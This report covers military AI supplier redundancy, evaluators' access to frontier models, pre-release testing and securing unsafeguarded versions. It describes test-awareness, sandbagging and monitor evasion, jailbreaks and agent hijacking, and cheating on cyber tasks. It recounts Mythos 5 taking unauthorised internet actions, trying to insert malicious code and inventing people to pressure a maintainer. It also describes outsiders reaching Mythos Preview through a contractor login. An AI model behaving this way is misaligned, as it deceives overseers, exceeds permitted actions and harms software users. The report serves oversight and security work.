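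The military could also keep operating by using several suppliers. If each has a 5% chance of being unavailable at a critical moment, the chance of three independent suppliers, all ready to use, being unavailable at once is one in 8,000. Unlike extra custodians of one model, extra suppliers do not make any particular set of weights easier to steal, because each guards its own. Michael has also argued for this approach, telling reporters in September that relying on one model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute, because the chosen model might have fallen behind its rivals. The same objection applies to a government copy, which starts to become outdated as soon as the government receives it.

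In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to put AI on classified networks. *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (Warren, 2026) lists them as SpaceX (now including xAI), OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. In it, Senator Warren complained that the department had disclosed almost nothing about the terms. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that the approvals covered networks for secret data and a still more sensitive level, though some contracts were unfinished. Several of the eight companies mainly supply chips or data centres, so the military has fewer than eight interchangeable models.

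Suppliers may also fail together. If all three models depend on a cloud provider that has a 2% chance of going down, the risk of losing all three is about 2%, however reliable the companies are separately. Companies can also refuse at the same time. OpenAI says that several other leading developers generally share its limits on domestic surveillance, autonomous weapons and automated high-stakes decisions. But according to Tillipman, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that at least one competitor, presumably xAI, would offer to do whatever the government wanted. It therefore seems unlikely that every capable company would refuse at once, at least in the United States. A country with one domestic developer, or none, has more reason to worry.

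Switching takes time, which is the main weakness of the reply. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk on 27 February 2026 and ordered its staff to stop using the company's models. On 10 September Michael said that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other suppliers and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. Six months is far too long in a war, though Michael also said that work on Maven, the military's main targeting software, had moved months earlier and that its users preferred the newer ChatGPT. But Toh and Mullins wrote in late October that it was still unclear whether the Pentagon had found an adequate replacement.

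Even if the Pentagon had held Claude's weights, changing models would still have caused much of that delay. Replacing a model means connecting the new one to data, rewriting instructions and testing the results, and a company other than the model's developer may control the software that this work depends on. Palantir owns the Maven platform and licenses it to the military, although taxpayers paid for its development. Toh and Mullins therefore want the government to rebuild its own ability to run the data systems that feed its models. That would make suppliers easier to replace without creating another copy of any model's weights.

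A government may also be able to force a company to keep serving it. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that if Anthropic had told the military to stop using Claude, the administration would have used "government powers" to keep it until a replacement was ready. Compulsion works when a company refuses service, but not when its servers have been destroyed. An encrypted reserve with divided keys is a better answer than a working copy held by an agency, both for that case and for a failure that stops every supplier at once, provided that the key-holders can act fast enough.

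Custody would also remove a check on the government. OpenAI's filters may be the only thing that could stop a forbidden use as it happens, since contract remedies come afterwards. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI engineer, argues that companies shouldn't have this role at all, because decisions about targeting are a state's responsibility. Tillipman wants Congress and the courts to set the limits. If they did, the military would have a stronger case for running a model without the vendor's approval, but it would still have to show why a second supplier or a sealed reserve was not enough.

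An agency could find out which work depends on its main model by switching the model off for a day, without warning staff, and seeing what the backup supplier fails to pick up. A reserve copy is worth considering for any work that stops and cannot wait.

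## Choosing how deep the testers' access goes

Testers seldom need a readable copy of a model's weights, but they may miss a good deal if they can only send questions and read answers. The government and the developer have to settle what else the testers will be allowed to see or change, and for how long. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides that decision into access to the model, information about it, and time.

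### Model access, information and time

Black-box access means that testers see only the model's outputs, but it can still be extensive. Charnock and colleagues include access to helpful-only versions, which were not trained to refuse, the ability to switch off the filters around the model, and access to the chain of thought, which is the reasoning that many models write out before they answer.

Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's internals. Testers might see the probability the model gives each possible next word, or some of its activations, which are the intermediate numbers it computes while processing text. They might also be able to fine-tune the model, which means training it further on their own examples. White-box access gives testers full access to the model, including its gradients, which show how the output would change if a number inside the calculation changed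 slightly.

Researchers define black-box, grey-box and white-box access differently. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) treats fine-tuning as a white-box technique, whereas Charnock and colleagues call it grey-box if testers only supply the data. An access agreement should therefore list the permitted operations rather than rely on these labels.

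Information covers the training data and the developer's deployment plans, test results and safety measures. For example, a tester who knows that the developer removed virology papers from the training data can better judge whether the model scored poorly on virology because it lacks the knowledge or because it refused to help.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI says that at least 20 working days is appropriate for most evaluations, but testers often get far less. Those who examined Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release had about a week. According to Charnock and colleagues, testers with three weeks or less can usually find only obvious problems, because they cannot design new tests or repeat the ones that failed.

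The paper combines the three dimensions into access levels:

| Level | Model access | Information | Working days | Might suit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, with helpful-only versions and visible reasoning | Mostly outlines, with more detail on safeguards | At least 20 | Minor updates and low-risk models |
| AL2 | Adds fine-tuning, next-word probabilities and filter scores | Adds test methods and deployment settings | At least 20 | Large jumps in capability |
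| AL3 | Adds all activations and gradients, and custom training methods | Adds dataset breakdowns and full internal reports | More than 20 | Releases that depend on the test results |

Charnock and colleagues thought developers could already offer AL2 without serious security risks. In January 2026 they wrote that outside testers had not yet tested a closed model with white-box access.

More of one dimension does not fully make up for a lack of another. Even complete training records may not reveal a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave, and white-box access is of little use if testers have no time to write the code to use it. But seeing next-word probabilities can save testers some time. Suppose a model picks the right answer to a multiple-choice question 30% of the time. Testers who see only its answers need about 230 tries to estimate that figure with a standard error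 of three percentage points. If they can see the probabilities, one request may be enough. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) gives this as a reason to let testers see the probabilities. The saving mostly disappears when the model reasons at length before answering, because the reasoning varies from one try to the next.

### The argument over black-box audits

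As far as the public knew in January 2024, outside audits of the leading closed models had relied on black-box access and limited documentation. Casper and colleagues argued that month that this was too little for a rigorous audit. A model can receive so many inputs that testers have to guess which ones matter, and finding no failure among those they try is weak evidence about the rest. With gradients, software can search for harmful inputs far more efficiently. Researchers developed several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by using white-box methods on open models, then trying the results on the closed ones.

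The argument also drew on fine-tuning research, which had found that training a model on a small number of harmful examples could almost entirely undo its safety training. Nobody can check for that by asking the model questions. Casper and colleagues also wanted auditors to have "outside-the-box" access to code, data and documents, which is close to what Charnock and colleagues now call model information.

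*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the minimum for an informative audit. Such access shows how the system behaves in practice, works with any model design and carries fewer risks than deeper access. This is compatible with the case for deeper access. A tester who gets a working attack plan through an API has shown that the model can produce one, and seeing the gradients would not strengthen that proof. Deeper access matters most when testers find nothing and have to decide how far to trust that result. Even then it offers no guarantee, because methods for interpreting a model's internals were still imperfect, as Casper and colleagues conceded.

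Researchers have since tried to work out how much confidence each depth of access justifies. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels. An audit at the lowest level takes a few weeks to a few months and relies on API access and the company's own statements. It can find dangerous capabilities that show up under standard methods, but may miss those that take more skill to draw out. At the next level, an audit takes months, and auditors get grey-box access and rerun some of the company's own tests. Brundage and colleagues very roughly estimate the cost at $300,000 to $600,000 for the lowest level and $1 million or more for the next. Auditors first get white-box access at the third level, which requires a commitment of several years. The fourth is meant to catch a company that is actively deceiving its auditors. Brundage and colleagues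 did not consider the third or fourth level feasible yet.

Brundage and colleagues also broadened the focus from the model to the company. A developer may run several versions of a model at once, including internal ones with fewer restrictions, so a thorough audit of the public version can miss the riskiest one. A government should find out which versions exist before it negotiates how deeply to examine any of them.

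### Models that recognise a test

A test of a model's conduct is informative only if the model would act the same way in ordinary use, and many models can tell tests from ordinary use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), a project that included AISI researchers, collected 746 records of models at work, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked 12 models which were which. Each model's score was the chance that it would rate a random test as more test-like than a random piece of real use, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest one tested from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors. These scores measure how well models can recognize a test when asked, not how often they notice one unprompted or behave differently when they do.

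The problem already affects pre-deployment tests. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days to test it, with high-volume access and visible reasoning on only two of them. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of one scenario. But across Apollo's tests at a high effort setting, Astra's reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of samples. Because Astra showed this awareness so often and the testing time was so short, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model either way. AISI gave a similar caution about its own simulated tests of Astra.

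Reading a model's reasoning reveals awareness of being tested only when the reasoning mentions it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) studied six open-weight models. In all six, a simple classifier that read the model's activations could separate test questions from real users' messages, with a score above 0.7 at the best layer. Yet when the models took an honesty test, at least 93.9% of each model's responses contained no sign of this awareness. The strength of the internal signal barely predicted which responses would mention a test. These models are much smaller than frontier ones, and the classifier may partly have detected differences in subject and style between test questions and ordinary chat.

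With white-box access, testers can weaken the internal signal, run the same scenario again and see whether the model behaves worse. Li and colleagues cite several experiments in which such interventions changed safety-related behaviour. The method is crude, however. When Heidari and colleagues altered the signal too strongly, one model sometimes returned nothing.

### Models that underperform on purpose

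Deliberate underperformance, which researchers call sandbagging, undermines capability tests in particular. Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reports that GPT-5 sometimes sandbagged to avoid having capabilities removed and so better pursue a long-term goal. The goals in the model's instructions strongly influenced how deceptive it was, so the finding does not show how often a model would sandbag in an ordinary test.

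A tester who sees only answers has trouble telling whether a model can't do a task or won't. Seeing its reasoning helps, but perhaps less than it used to. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform, the model could evade monitors built to detect sandbagging. Astra was also much better than earlier models at following instructions about how to write its reasoning, such as alternating capital and small letters. On reasoning of moderate length, it followed such instructions 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for its predecessor. Astra was following OpenAI's instructions in these experiments, and OpenAI found no sign that the model could hide complex reasoning inside unrelated text. Still, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) stresses the need for ways to audit models beyond reading their chain of thought.

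To check for sandbagging, testers can fine-tune the model on a few good answers and then ask it different questions of the same kind. If its score rises much more than so little training could explain, the model probably had the ability already. A score that stays low is weaker evidence that the model lacks the ability, because the training may have failed to bring it out. Classifiers that use the model's activations may also help detect sandbagging, but they require deeper access.

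### White-box tests on the developer's machines

Casper and colleagues call access "de facto white-box" if testers can run any analysis on the model but cannot copy its weights. The developer can provide this by supplying a mock model with the same structure but worthless weights. The testers write and debug their code on the mock model, then submit the code to the developer, who checks it for anything that would leak the real weights, runs it on the real model and returns the results. Alternatively, the testers can work in a secure room at the developer's offices, where they can correct mistakes as they go.

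The exported results have to be small. Suppose a model has 100 layers, each producing 10,000 two-byte activations for every word fragment. A prompt of 1,000 fragments would produce two gigabytes of activations, twice the monthly export limit RAND suggested for a researcher. A classifier's score for the same prompt takes a few bytes. The content of the results also matters, because some combinations of weights and activations could let a recipient reconstruct the weights. Casper and colleagues therefore suggest a procedure for settling disputes when a developer objects to a particular request.

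Remote testers cannot see whether the developer ran their code on the right model, left out some runs or changed the results. Bucknall and colleagues point out that a developer has a commercial reason to submit one version for testing and release another. A hash can identify a file of weights, but it does not prove that the developer used that file. Testers can repeat some requests after release and compare the answers statistically. This may expose a substitution but could miss small changes. The developer could also train its next model to do well on the testers' questions. Hardware enclaves with attestation could address both problems.

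### Matching the access to the test

The least access that will do depends on what the government wants to find out.

| Test | Least access needed | What more access adds |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | Black-box, with a helpful-only version, filters off and reasoning visible | Fine-tuning gives a better estimate of the upper limit |
| Resistance to misuse | Black-box, with the same model and filters that users will get | Filter scores and gradients help to find weaknesses |
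| Hidden goals | White-box, run remotely, if a clean result is to count for much | Training records may suggest where to look |
| Effects of fine-tuning | Grey-box, with no filter on the testers' training data | Custom training methods allow stronger attempts |

To test resistance to misuse, testers need the finished product, because a helpful-only version has no refusals to overcome. Ideally, they can also turn each filter on or off, so that they can tell which safeguard stopped an attack. OpenAI and Anthropic have already given AISI and CAISI several versions of their filters, along with details such as filter scores.

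Black-box tests can reveal hidden goals if the model acts on them, but a model that recognises the test might not act on them. The effects of fine-tuning matter most when customers will be able to fine-tune the model. They also matter if someone might steal the weights and train the model to stop refusing requests.

### A biological-weapons test in ten working days

Suppose a government has ten working days to find out whether a new model could help someone make a biological weapon. The answer may be hard to judge. When Anthropic assessed its Mythos 5 model in June 2026, it judged that the model fell short of the company's threshold for helping to create novel chemical and biological weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It also thought that the version without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

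Ten days is half of what the European code recommends, so the testers should ask only for access they can use in that time. They need a helpful-only version of the model with the filters off, visible reasoning and high limits on requests. They should also ask for the developer's own biology results, a list of the topics it removed from the training data, and fine-tuning on a small set of examples prepared in advance. Full dataset records would take too long to read. Code reviews for white-box work would probably take up all ten days, unless the testers already had working code from an earlier model.

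The team should try out its tests on an older model beforehand, so that it doesn't spend the first days fixing software. It could then use the time as follows:

- Days 1 and 2: run the prepared question sets, compare the scores with the developer's and start the fine-tuning.
- Days 3 to 6: have biologists work through long tasks with the model, giving it search and laboratory-planning tools.
- Days 7 and 8: repeat any surprising failures and put the same questions to the fine-tuned version.
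- Days 9 and 10: check the results, brief the developer and write the report.

Ten days is enough to establish that a model gives expert help with a dangerous step. If it does, the developer should strengthen its safeguards or delay the release. If the testers find nothing, they can report only that these methods drew out no such help in the time available. A result near the threshold, or a large improvement after fine-tuning, would be a reason to ask for the other ten days. Until that further testing is done, the developer should apply the safeguards it would use for a model that had crossed the threshold.

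## Running a test before release on the developer's servers

The AI Security Institute prepares most of the test before it gets access to the model, so that a team with ten days of access does not spend the first three deciding what to measure. Its staff design, review and approve the experiments and draft the report that will contain the results, a process the institute calls preregistration. The plan covers the risk, the tasks, the scoring, the people or older models used for comparison, and the kind of headline claim the team expects to make. It leaves out the final prompts and settings, because testers can only find those by working with the model. Approving the plan beforehand also makes it harder to quietly drop a test when the result is awkward.

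### Scope and confidentiality

The government and the developer first agree on which risks the team will test, which versions of the model it may use and who will see the results. The scope should specify the kind of attacker as well as the subject. If the concern is amateurs using a chatbot, the test questions should resemble what amateurs would ask, and AISI suggests taking them from recorded conversations with amateurs.

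The agreement should also say which results would require the developer to act. When AISI described its methods in October 2024, it was still working towards deciding in advance which scores count as crossing a capability threshold, a level of ability that calls for extra precautions. Without an agreed threshold, people who already have a launch date will decide what a borderline score means.

To protect developers' secrets, AISI divides its staff into groups, keeps a list of who is in each, and gives each group only the information it needs. It uses one code name for each main company and another for each pre-release test. In return, it wants developers to promise not to log its questions. The developer may still need some records for security, so the agreement should list which ones it can keep and for how long.

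The test machines can reveal what the code names hide. In April 2026 AISI described running OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, in a sandbox (a sealed-off test environment) on AISI's research platform. Despite AISI's countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of the research. A frontier model might also work out that it is inside a government testing institute, which would give it good reason to suspect a test.

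### The snapshot and the accounts

Developers may keep training a model until shortly before its release, so the government and the developer need to agree on a snapshot, a saved version that will not change during the test. The developer sets the snapshot aside and records its hash. The developer should also freeze the filters, hidden instructions and tools around the model, because a change to any of them can make a test result out of date.

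Testers who work through an API cannot check the hash themselves, so if they plan to repeat some requests after release, they should send the first set on day one. The agreement should say which later changes require further testing. AISI's examples include adding web search, training the model for a particular field and letting it handle longer documents.

If the final snapshot will arrive too late, testers could run most of the tests on an earlier "proxy" model that closely resembles it. AISI was considering this in 2024, but it did not yet know how to define or check the resemblance.

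The developer then opens the accounts. Testers need separate accounts for the helpful-only version and the version that users will get, to keep the results apart. They also need high limits on tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. AISI's simulated network attacks allow up to 100 million tokens per attempt, so ten attempts can use a billion. An account limited to 200,000 tokens a minute would take three and a half days to process that many.

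### Drawing out full capability

A model's first score on a task is often well below what it can do. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) describes how staff spent two weeks improving the software around a single model, including its instructions and the tool it used to run commands. The model's success rate on a set of cyber tasks rose by nearly ten percentage points, and it reached a 25% success rate with only about 13% of the tokens it had needed before.

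Many testers get less than two weeks with a new model, which is another reason to prepare on an older one. The team should also use separate tasks for tuning and scoring. Otherwise it may fit the software to particular tasks and overestimate what the model can do on others.

Testers may not have drawn out a model's full ability if its score is still rising when the token budget runs out, if the developer got a much higher score on similar tasks, or if the logs show many refusals and broken tools. In any of these cases, the team should report its result as a minimum. AISI admits that its figures may be too low, because it often lacks fine-tuning access, does not use as much computing power as it could, and does not always build special software for each model.

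Scores can also be too high if a model cheats, which means it gets the answer without doing the work the testers meant to measure, for example by finding a published solution online. In July 2026 AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability tests. Someone therefore has to read the records of successful attempts as well as failed ones.

### From quick tasks to simulated attacks

AISI's plan is to start with cheap tests and go further only if they turn up something worrying. It described three tiers as an ideal that it had not yet reached:

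| Tier | Work | Testing time | When to use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Automated tasks across many subjects | A few days, or one to two weeks with checks and a report | To spot possible concerns quickly |
| 2 | Tuning by hand, new attacks and some expert work | One to two weeks | When tier 1 shows a relevant gain in a risky area |
| 3 | Full expert attacks, and perhaps trials with human volunteers | Several weeks | After a large jump or a worrying tier 2 result |

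Completing all three could take more than a month. Private testers often have less time than even the first tier requires. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* gives 48 to 72 hours as the typical turnaround for the company's cyber tests. A team with too few days tends to report only one attempt at each task, leave failures unexplained and not recheck surprising results. It may also miss its own mistakes. OpenAI corrected GPT-6 Astra's scores on HealthBench, a medical test, 19 days after the model's release because it had set up the test wrongly. A visiting team with three days would have had little chance of catching a similar error in its own work.

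In the first tier, a second AI model usually grades the answers, using marking guides written by experts. AISI checks these grades against those of human experts, but still advises against drawing strong conclusions from automated tests alone. To test cyber skills, AISI often uses capture-the-flag tasks, in which the model has to break into a computer system and find a hidden piece of text.

For example, AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview and published its results six days after Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. This figure is an average over five runs of up to 50 million tokens each.

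Those tasks test one skill at a time, but a real attacker has to combine many. AISI therefore built The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, from first exploring it to controlling all of it. AISI estimated that a person would need 20 hours to finish. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of its 10 attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview did not finish Cooling Tower, a second simulation centred on industrial equipment. It got stuck among the ordinary computers, so the failure reveals little about its skill with the equipment.

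Neither simulation had anyone defending the network, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly protected networks once it had a way in, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. Ten attempts is also a small sample. A model that can finish a task one time in ten would fail all ten attempts about 35% of the time, so ten failures are weak evidence that a model cannot do the task.

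AISI later received a newer snapshot of the same model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this snapshot finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. The improvement on The Last Ones could be luck. If the two snapshots were equally good, a gap at least that large in the newer one's favour would appear nearly one time in five. The Cooling Tower result is harder to dismiss, because no model had finished that test before. Anyone who relied only on the April results would have underestimated the newer snapshot, which still had the same model name. Tests on proxy models could mislead in the same way, since two snapshots of one model should resemble each other more closely than most proxies resemble the final product.

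### Expert attacks on the safeguards

Human experts look for what the automated tasks miss. Some follow a fixed scenario, such as the steps of a particular crime, and see how much the model will help with each step. Others start from a broad goal, such as making a lot of money, and improvise. This takes so much labour that AISI's experts usually try each scenario only once.

Experts also look for jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to answer requests that it should refuse. A universal jailbreak works on many such requests. By December 2025 AISI had found one for every system it had tested, though some had become much harder to find. The Trends Report compares two leading systems released six months apart, both tested with requests about biological misuse. For the earlier system, an expert needed ten minutes to find and apply a publicly known trick, which worked 98% of the time.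 The later system took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new, complex attack, which worked 89% of the time.

That comparison covers only two systems and one of the most heavily defended subjects. In another comparison, AISI's experts needed five hours to find a universal jailbreak for biological requests, but only ten minutes for other forbidden requests to the same model. A developer would therefore be exaggerating if it quoted the 40-fold figure as a measure of its safeguards in general. The figures also measure only whether the model complied, not whether its answers were correct or a novice could use them. Hours of expert work are still worth recording, because a team can repeat the exercise on the next model to see whether the defences have improved.

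### Keeping the test within its limits

A cyber test can do damage if the model acts outside the simulation. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a July evaluation in which AISI tested seven models on two simulated networks, over 122 runs. AISI had given the models internet access so they could download tools, and had turned off the developers' cyber filters. Across ten of the runs, models took 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the most serious case, it tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

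AISI's instructions were part of the cause. According to OpenAI (2026), whose GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two actions, AISI told the models which simulated networks they could attack and named several systems that were off limits, but did not tell them how they could use the open internet. In some runs, AISI had also set up the task incorrectly, so that it appeared impossible to the model without breaking the rules. However, the same behaviour occurred in some runs where the model had everything it needed. Testers therefore have to include the agreed scope in the model's instructions and also enforce it with network controls that work even when the model does not follow its instructions.

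The evaluation had been running for three days before AISI's general security monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. AISI stopped everything within about an hour. It now plans to monitor such tests as they run and to require a reason for any internet access. OpenAI learned of its model's part on 3 August, six days after the discovery. An agreement could set a much shorter deadline for telling the developer, which may have other testers running the same model in similar conditions.

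### Reporting flaws and retesting the fixes

Testers should report a serious flaw on the day they confirm it, without waiting for the final report. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) describes how CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that can use websites and other software on a person's behalf. CAISI first thought that other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. It then combined them with a hijacking attack, in which hidden instructions take over the agent, and the combination worked about half the time. A skilled attacker could have used it to control the computers that the agent could reach in that session and impersonate the user on websites where they had logged in.

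OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of hearing about them. CAISI's early access to ChatGPT Agent helped it understand the design, but CAISI attacked the product after release, so the quick fix protected people who were already using it. The case shows why testers should keep working on a flaw that looks harmless, which is hard when they have only a few days.

AISI's work on ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 was less hurried. It began in May 2025 and continued through the two releases, in July and August. OpenAI supplied helpful-only models, its internal policies and prototypes of its safeguards against biological misuse. It let AISI read the reasoning of the models that monitor conversations and switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts. The teams met about once a week. AISI attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and AISI attacked again.

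AISI produced more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. Some led OpenAI to change the product or the way it enforced its policies, and others led it to retrain its filters. One group of flaws let harmful material in or out without the filters checking it. The testers found these by trying the whole product, and could have missed them by testing only the model. By the end, AISI thought the safeguards were substantially stronger. Finding a universal jailbreak still seemed possible, but it took sophisticated methods and set off many warnings, which would probably have got an ordinary attacker banned.

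This account comes mostly from OpenAI, which has an interest in telling a success story. AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms that OpenAI and Anthropic gave it deep access, including to non-public tools and safeguard details, but does not list the flaws or the repairs.

A retest should include new versions of each attack, because the developer may have blocked little more than the exact wording of the old one. OpenAI took a similar precaution in its own jailbreak tests of GPT-6 Astra, where half the prompts came from an attacking model that the company had not used to produce training data. The timetable also has to allow for the kind of repair. A software bug may take a day to fix, but retraining a filter and checking that it doesn't block innocent requests is likely to take longer.

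Developers do not act on some of the flaws that testers find. The government can see which ones if it shares a log with the developer that records each flaw, the developer's reply, the repair and the retest. The developer can reasonably answer that a risk is too small to fix, provided someone senior signs the decision. If the log still has no replies on launch day, the testing has not made the model's users safer, even though the government has learned something about the model.

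### What the public gets to see

AISI publishes some results in detail. Its account of Mythos Preview gives the scores, the number of attempts and the token budgets. But the Trends Report identifies systems only by letters, so readers cannot tell which developers' safeguards improved. AISI also withholds the details of its most dangerous tasks to prevent misuse.

CAISI has published much less about its work. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, from May 2026, reports more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased leading models. Evaluators from other parts of government could take part and regularly gave feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national-security experts from several agencies that CAISI brings together. The announcement does not give the models' names, the scores or the length of the tests, or say whether any developer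 changed or delayed a model because of CAISI's findings. The 40 evaluations could all be thorough, or many could be brief.

In late 2024, CAISI's predecessor and AISI published joint pre-release evaluations of OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In July 2026, CAISI and AISI reported that Kimi K3, a Chinese model, was behind the leading closed American models in cyber capability.

Governments have good reasons to keep some results secret, especially results that would help an attacker. But if they publish nothing, the public has to rely on the developer's account of the model. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, it described the model as better aligned than its predecessor and better at staying within its authorised scope. On 28 September AISI reported that, in simulations, Astra made unauthorised supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. Such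 attacks tamper with software that other people rely on. Both findings can be true, since they come from different tests, but someone who read only OpenAI's summary would have had a more favourable view of the model.

A government could publish a short notice with each release it tests that would not help attackers. The notice would identify the model and snapshot, the subjects tested, the kind of access and the number of days. It would also say whether the testers found serious flaws and whether the developer had fixed them by the release date. The government and the developer should agree on the format at the start, before either knows whether the results will be embarrassing.

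## Protecting model versions that have no safeguards

A team that measures dangerous capabilities needs a version of the model that will answer its questions. If the public version refuses to plan a cyber-attack, the team learns that the safeguards stopped that request, but not what the model could do for someone who got past them, as AISI's jailbreaks showed experts can. Developers therefore give trusted testers either a helpful-only model or the ordinary model with some of its filters switched off, but anyone who gets into a tester's account can use that version too.

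### A stolen login and a stolen copy

A login to a model without safeguards would help a criminal break into a hospital's network as much as the weights would. The login is more convenient in one respect, because the developer supplies the processors that run the model.

Safeguards also hinder someone who steals a login more than someone who steals the weights. A thief with the weights of the public version can run it without filters and train away its refusals, so stealing a helpful-only copy instead saves only a little work. A thief with an ordinary customer's login still faces every refusal and filter, but one with a tester's login avoids most of them and can do much of the harm of stolen weights for as long as the login works.

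It is still a smaller loss than a copy, because the developer can do something about it afterwards.

| | Stolen login | Stolen copy |
|---|---|---|
| Ending the misuse | The developer closes the account | Nobody can recall the file |
| Amount of use | Up to the account's limit | As much as the thief's hardware allows |
| Evidence | Logs can show what the thief asked | None, unless the thief reveals it |
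| Altering the model | Only if the account allows fine-tuning | Without restriction |

These advantages depend on someone setting the limit, reading the logs and noticing the theft. Closing the account does not take back the answers the thief has already received.

### RUSI's framework for outside access

The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence think tank in London, has tried to sort the risks of letting outsiders test closed models. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, drew on three workshops and advice from 39 experts, with support from Google. They list seven categories of risk:

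- Model theft: someone obtains a working copy, by taking the weights or by training another model on the answers.
- Capability reconstruction: someone learns enough about the training to build a similar model.
- Model manipulation: someone alters the model, for example by planting a backdoor.
- Safety bypass: someone gets around the safeguards with a jailbreak or hidden instructions.
- Accidental exposure: a mistake reveals sensitive information.
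- Credential compromise: someone obtains a tester's login.
- Access persistence: a tester's access continues after the agreed period, and someone exploits it.

They treat weaponisation, the use of the model to cause real harm, as a possible outcome of the others. They then rate each risk for each type of access. A rating is high if the access is the main means of carrying out the attack, medium if it helps substantially and low if it contributes only indirectly. The summary counts six types of access and the main text seven, while the full matrix has eight rows:

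| Type of access | Risks rated high |
|---|---|
| Asking questions and seeing answers | Safety bypass |
| Reading the model's internals | Model theft, accidental exposure |
| Changing the model's internals | Model manipulation, safety bypass, weaponisation, access persistence |
| Configuration, such as hidden instructions | None |
| Training data | Capability reconstruction, accidental exposure |
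| Test data and results | Accidental exposure |
| Tools and connections around the model | Access persistence |
| Computing infrastructure | Credential compromise, access persistence |

Hurel and colleagues call the ratings indicative and expect to revise them. The ratings are a useful checklist, but they follow the depth of access and ignore which version of the model the tester reaches. Question-and-answer access gets only a medium rating for both credential compromise and weaponisation. That seems fair for the public version, but the same login deserves a higher rating when it opens a version without safeguards, because someone who steals it has little or nothing left to bypass.

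The framework also includes a table of controls, which covers technical measures, procedures and contract terms. It makes the developer responsible for every technical measure, treats nearly everything else as a joint duty, and assigns no control to the evaluator alone. The table has no row for model manipulation, which means changing the model's internals, even though Hurel and colleagues consider this the most dangerous type of access.

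The framework covers only private evaluation companies and independent researchers, not government regulators. Much of it would suit a body like AISI or CAISI, but developers may have less bargaining power with a government. A developer can insist on inspecting a small company's security before opening an account. It may find that harder with a government, particularly one that can regulate it or that keeps its networks secret. A government therefore has to take sole responsibility for some controls, starting with the machines and networks its own testers use.

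### Outsiders reach Claude Mythos Preview

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, it limited the model to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. A handful of people in a private online forum gained access the same day, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026). One of them worked for a contractor that evaluated Anthropic's models and had permission to use some of them. The group combined that person's login with information from a data breach at Mercor, an AI-training start-up, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026). The breach had revealed the pattern Anthropic used for its models' online locations, so the group could guess where the new one was.

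The group then used the model regularly. According to the Bloomberg report, quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users*, members avoided cybersecurity requests and tried tasks such as building simple websites, hoping that Anthropic would not notice. Bloomberg's source provided screenshots and a live demonstration, and said that the group could also use other unreleased Anthropic models. The group still had access when Bloomberg published its story two weeks after the announcement. Anthropic said that it was investigating and had no sign that the activity had spread beyond the contractor's environment or affected Anthropic's own systems.

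As far as these reports show, the group reached a restricted model, not a version without safeguards, but the same weaknesses could have exposed one. A stronger password would not have helped, because the group used a real login. The more important failure was apparently that a login issued for some models also gave access to another, if the user knew where to look. Filters for dangerous requests would not have caught the group, because it was building websites.

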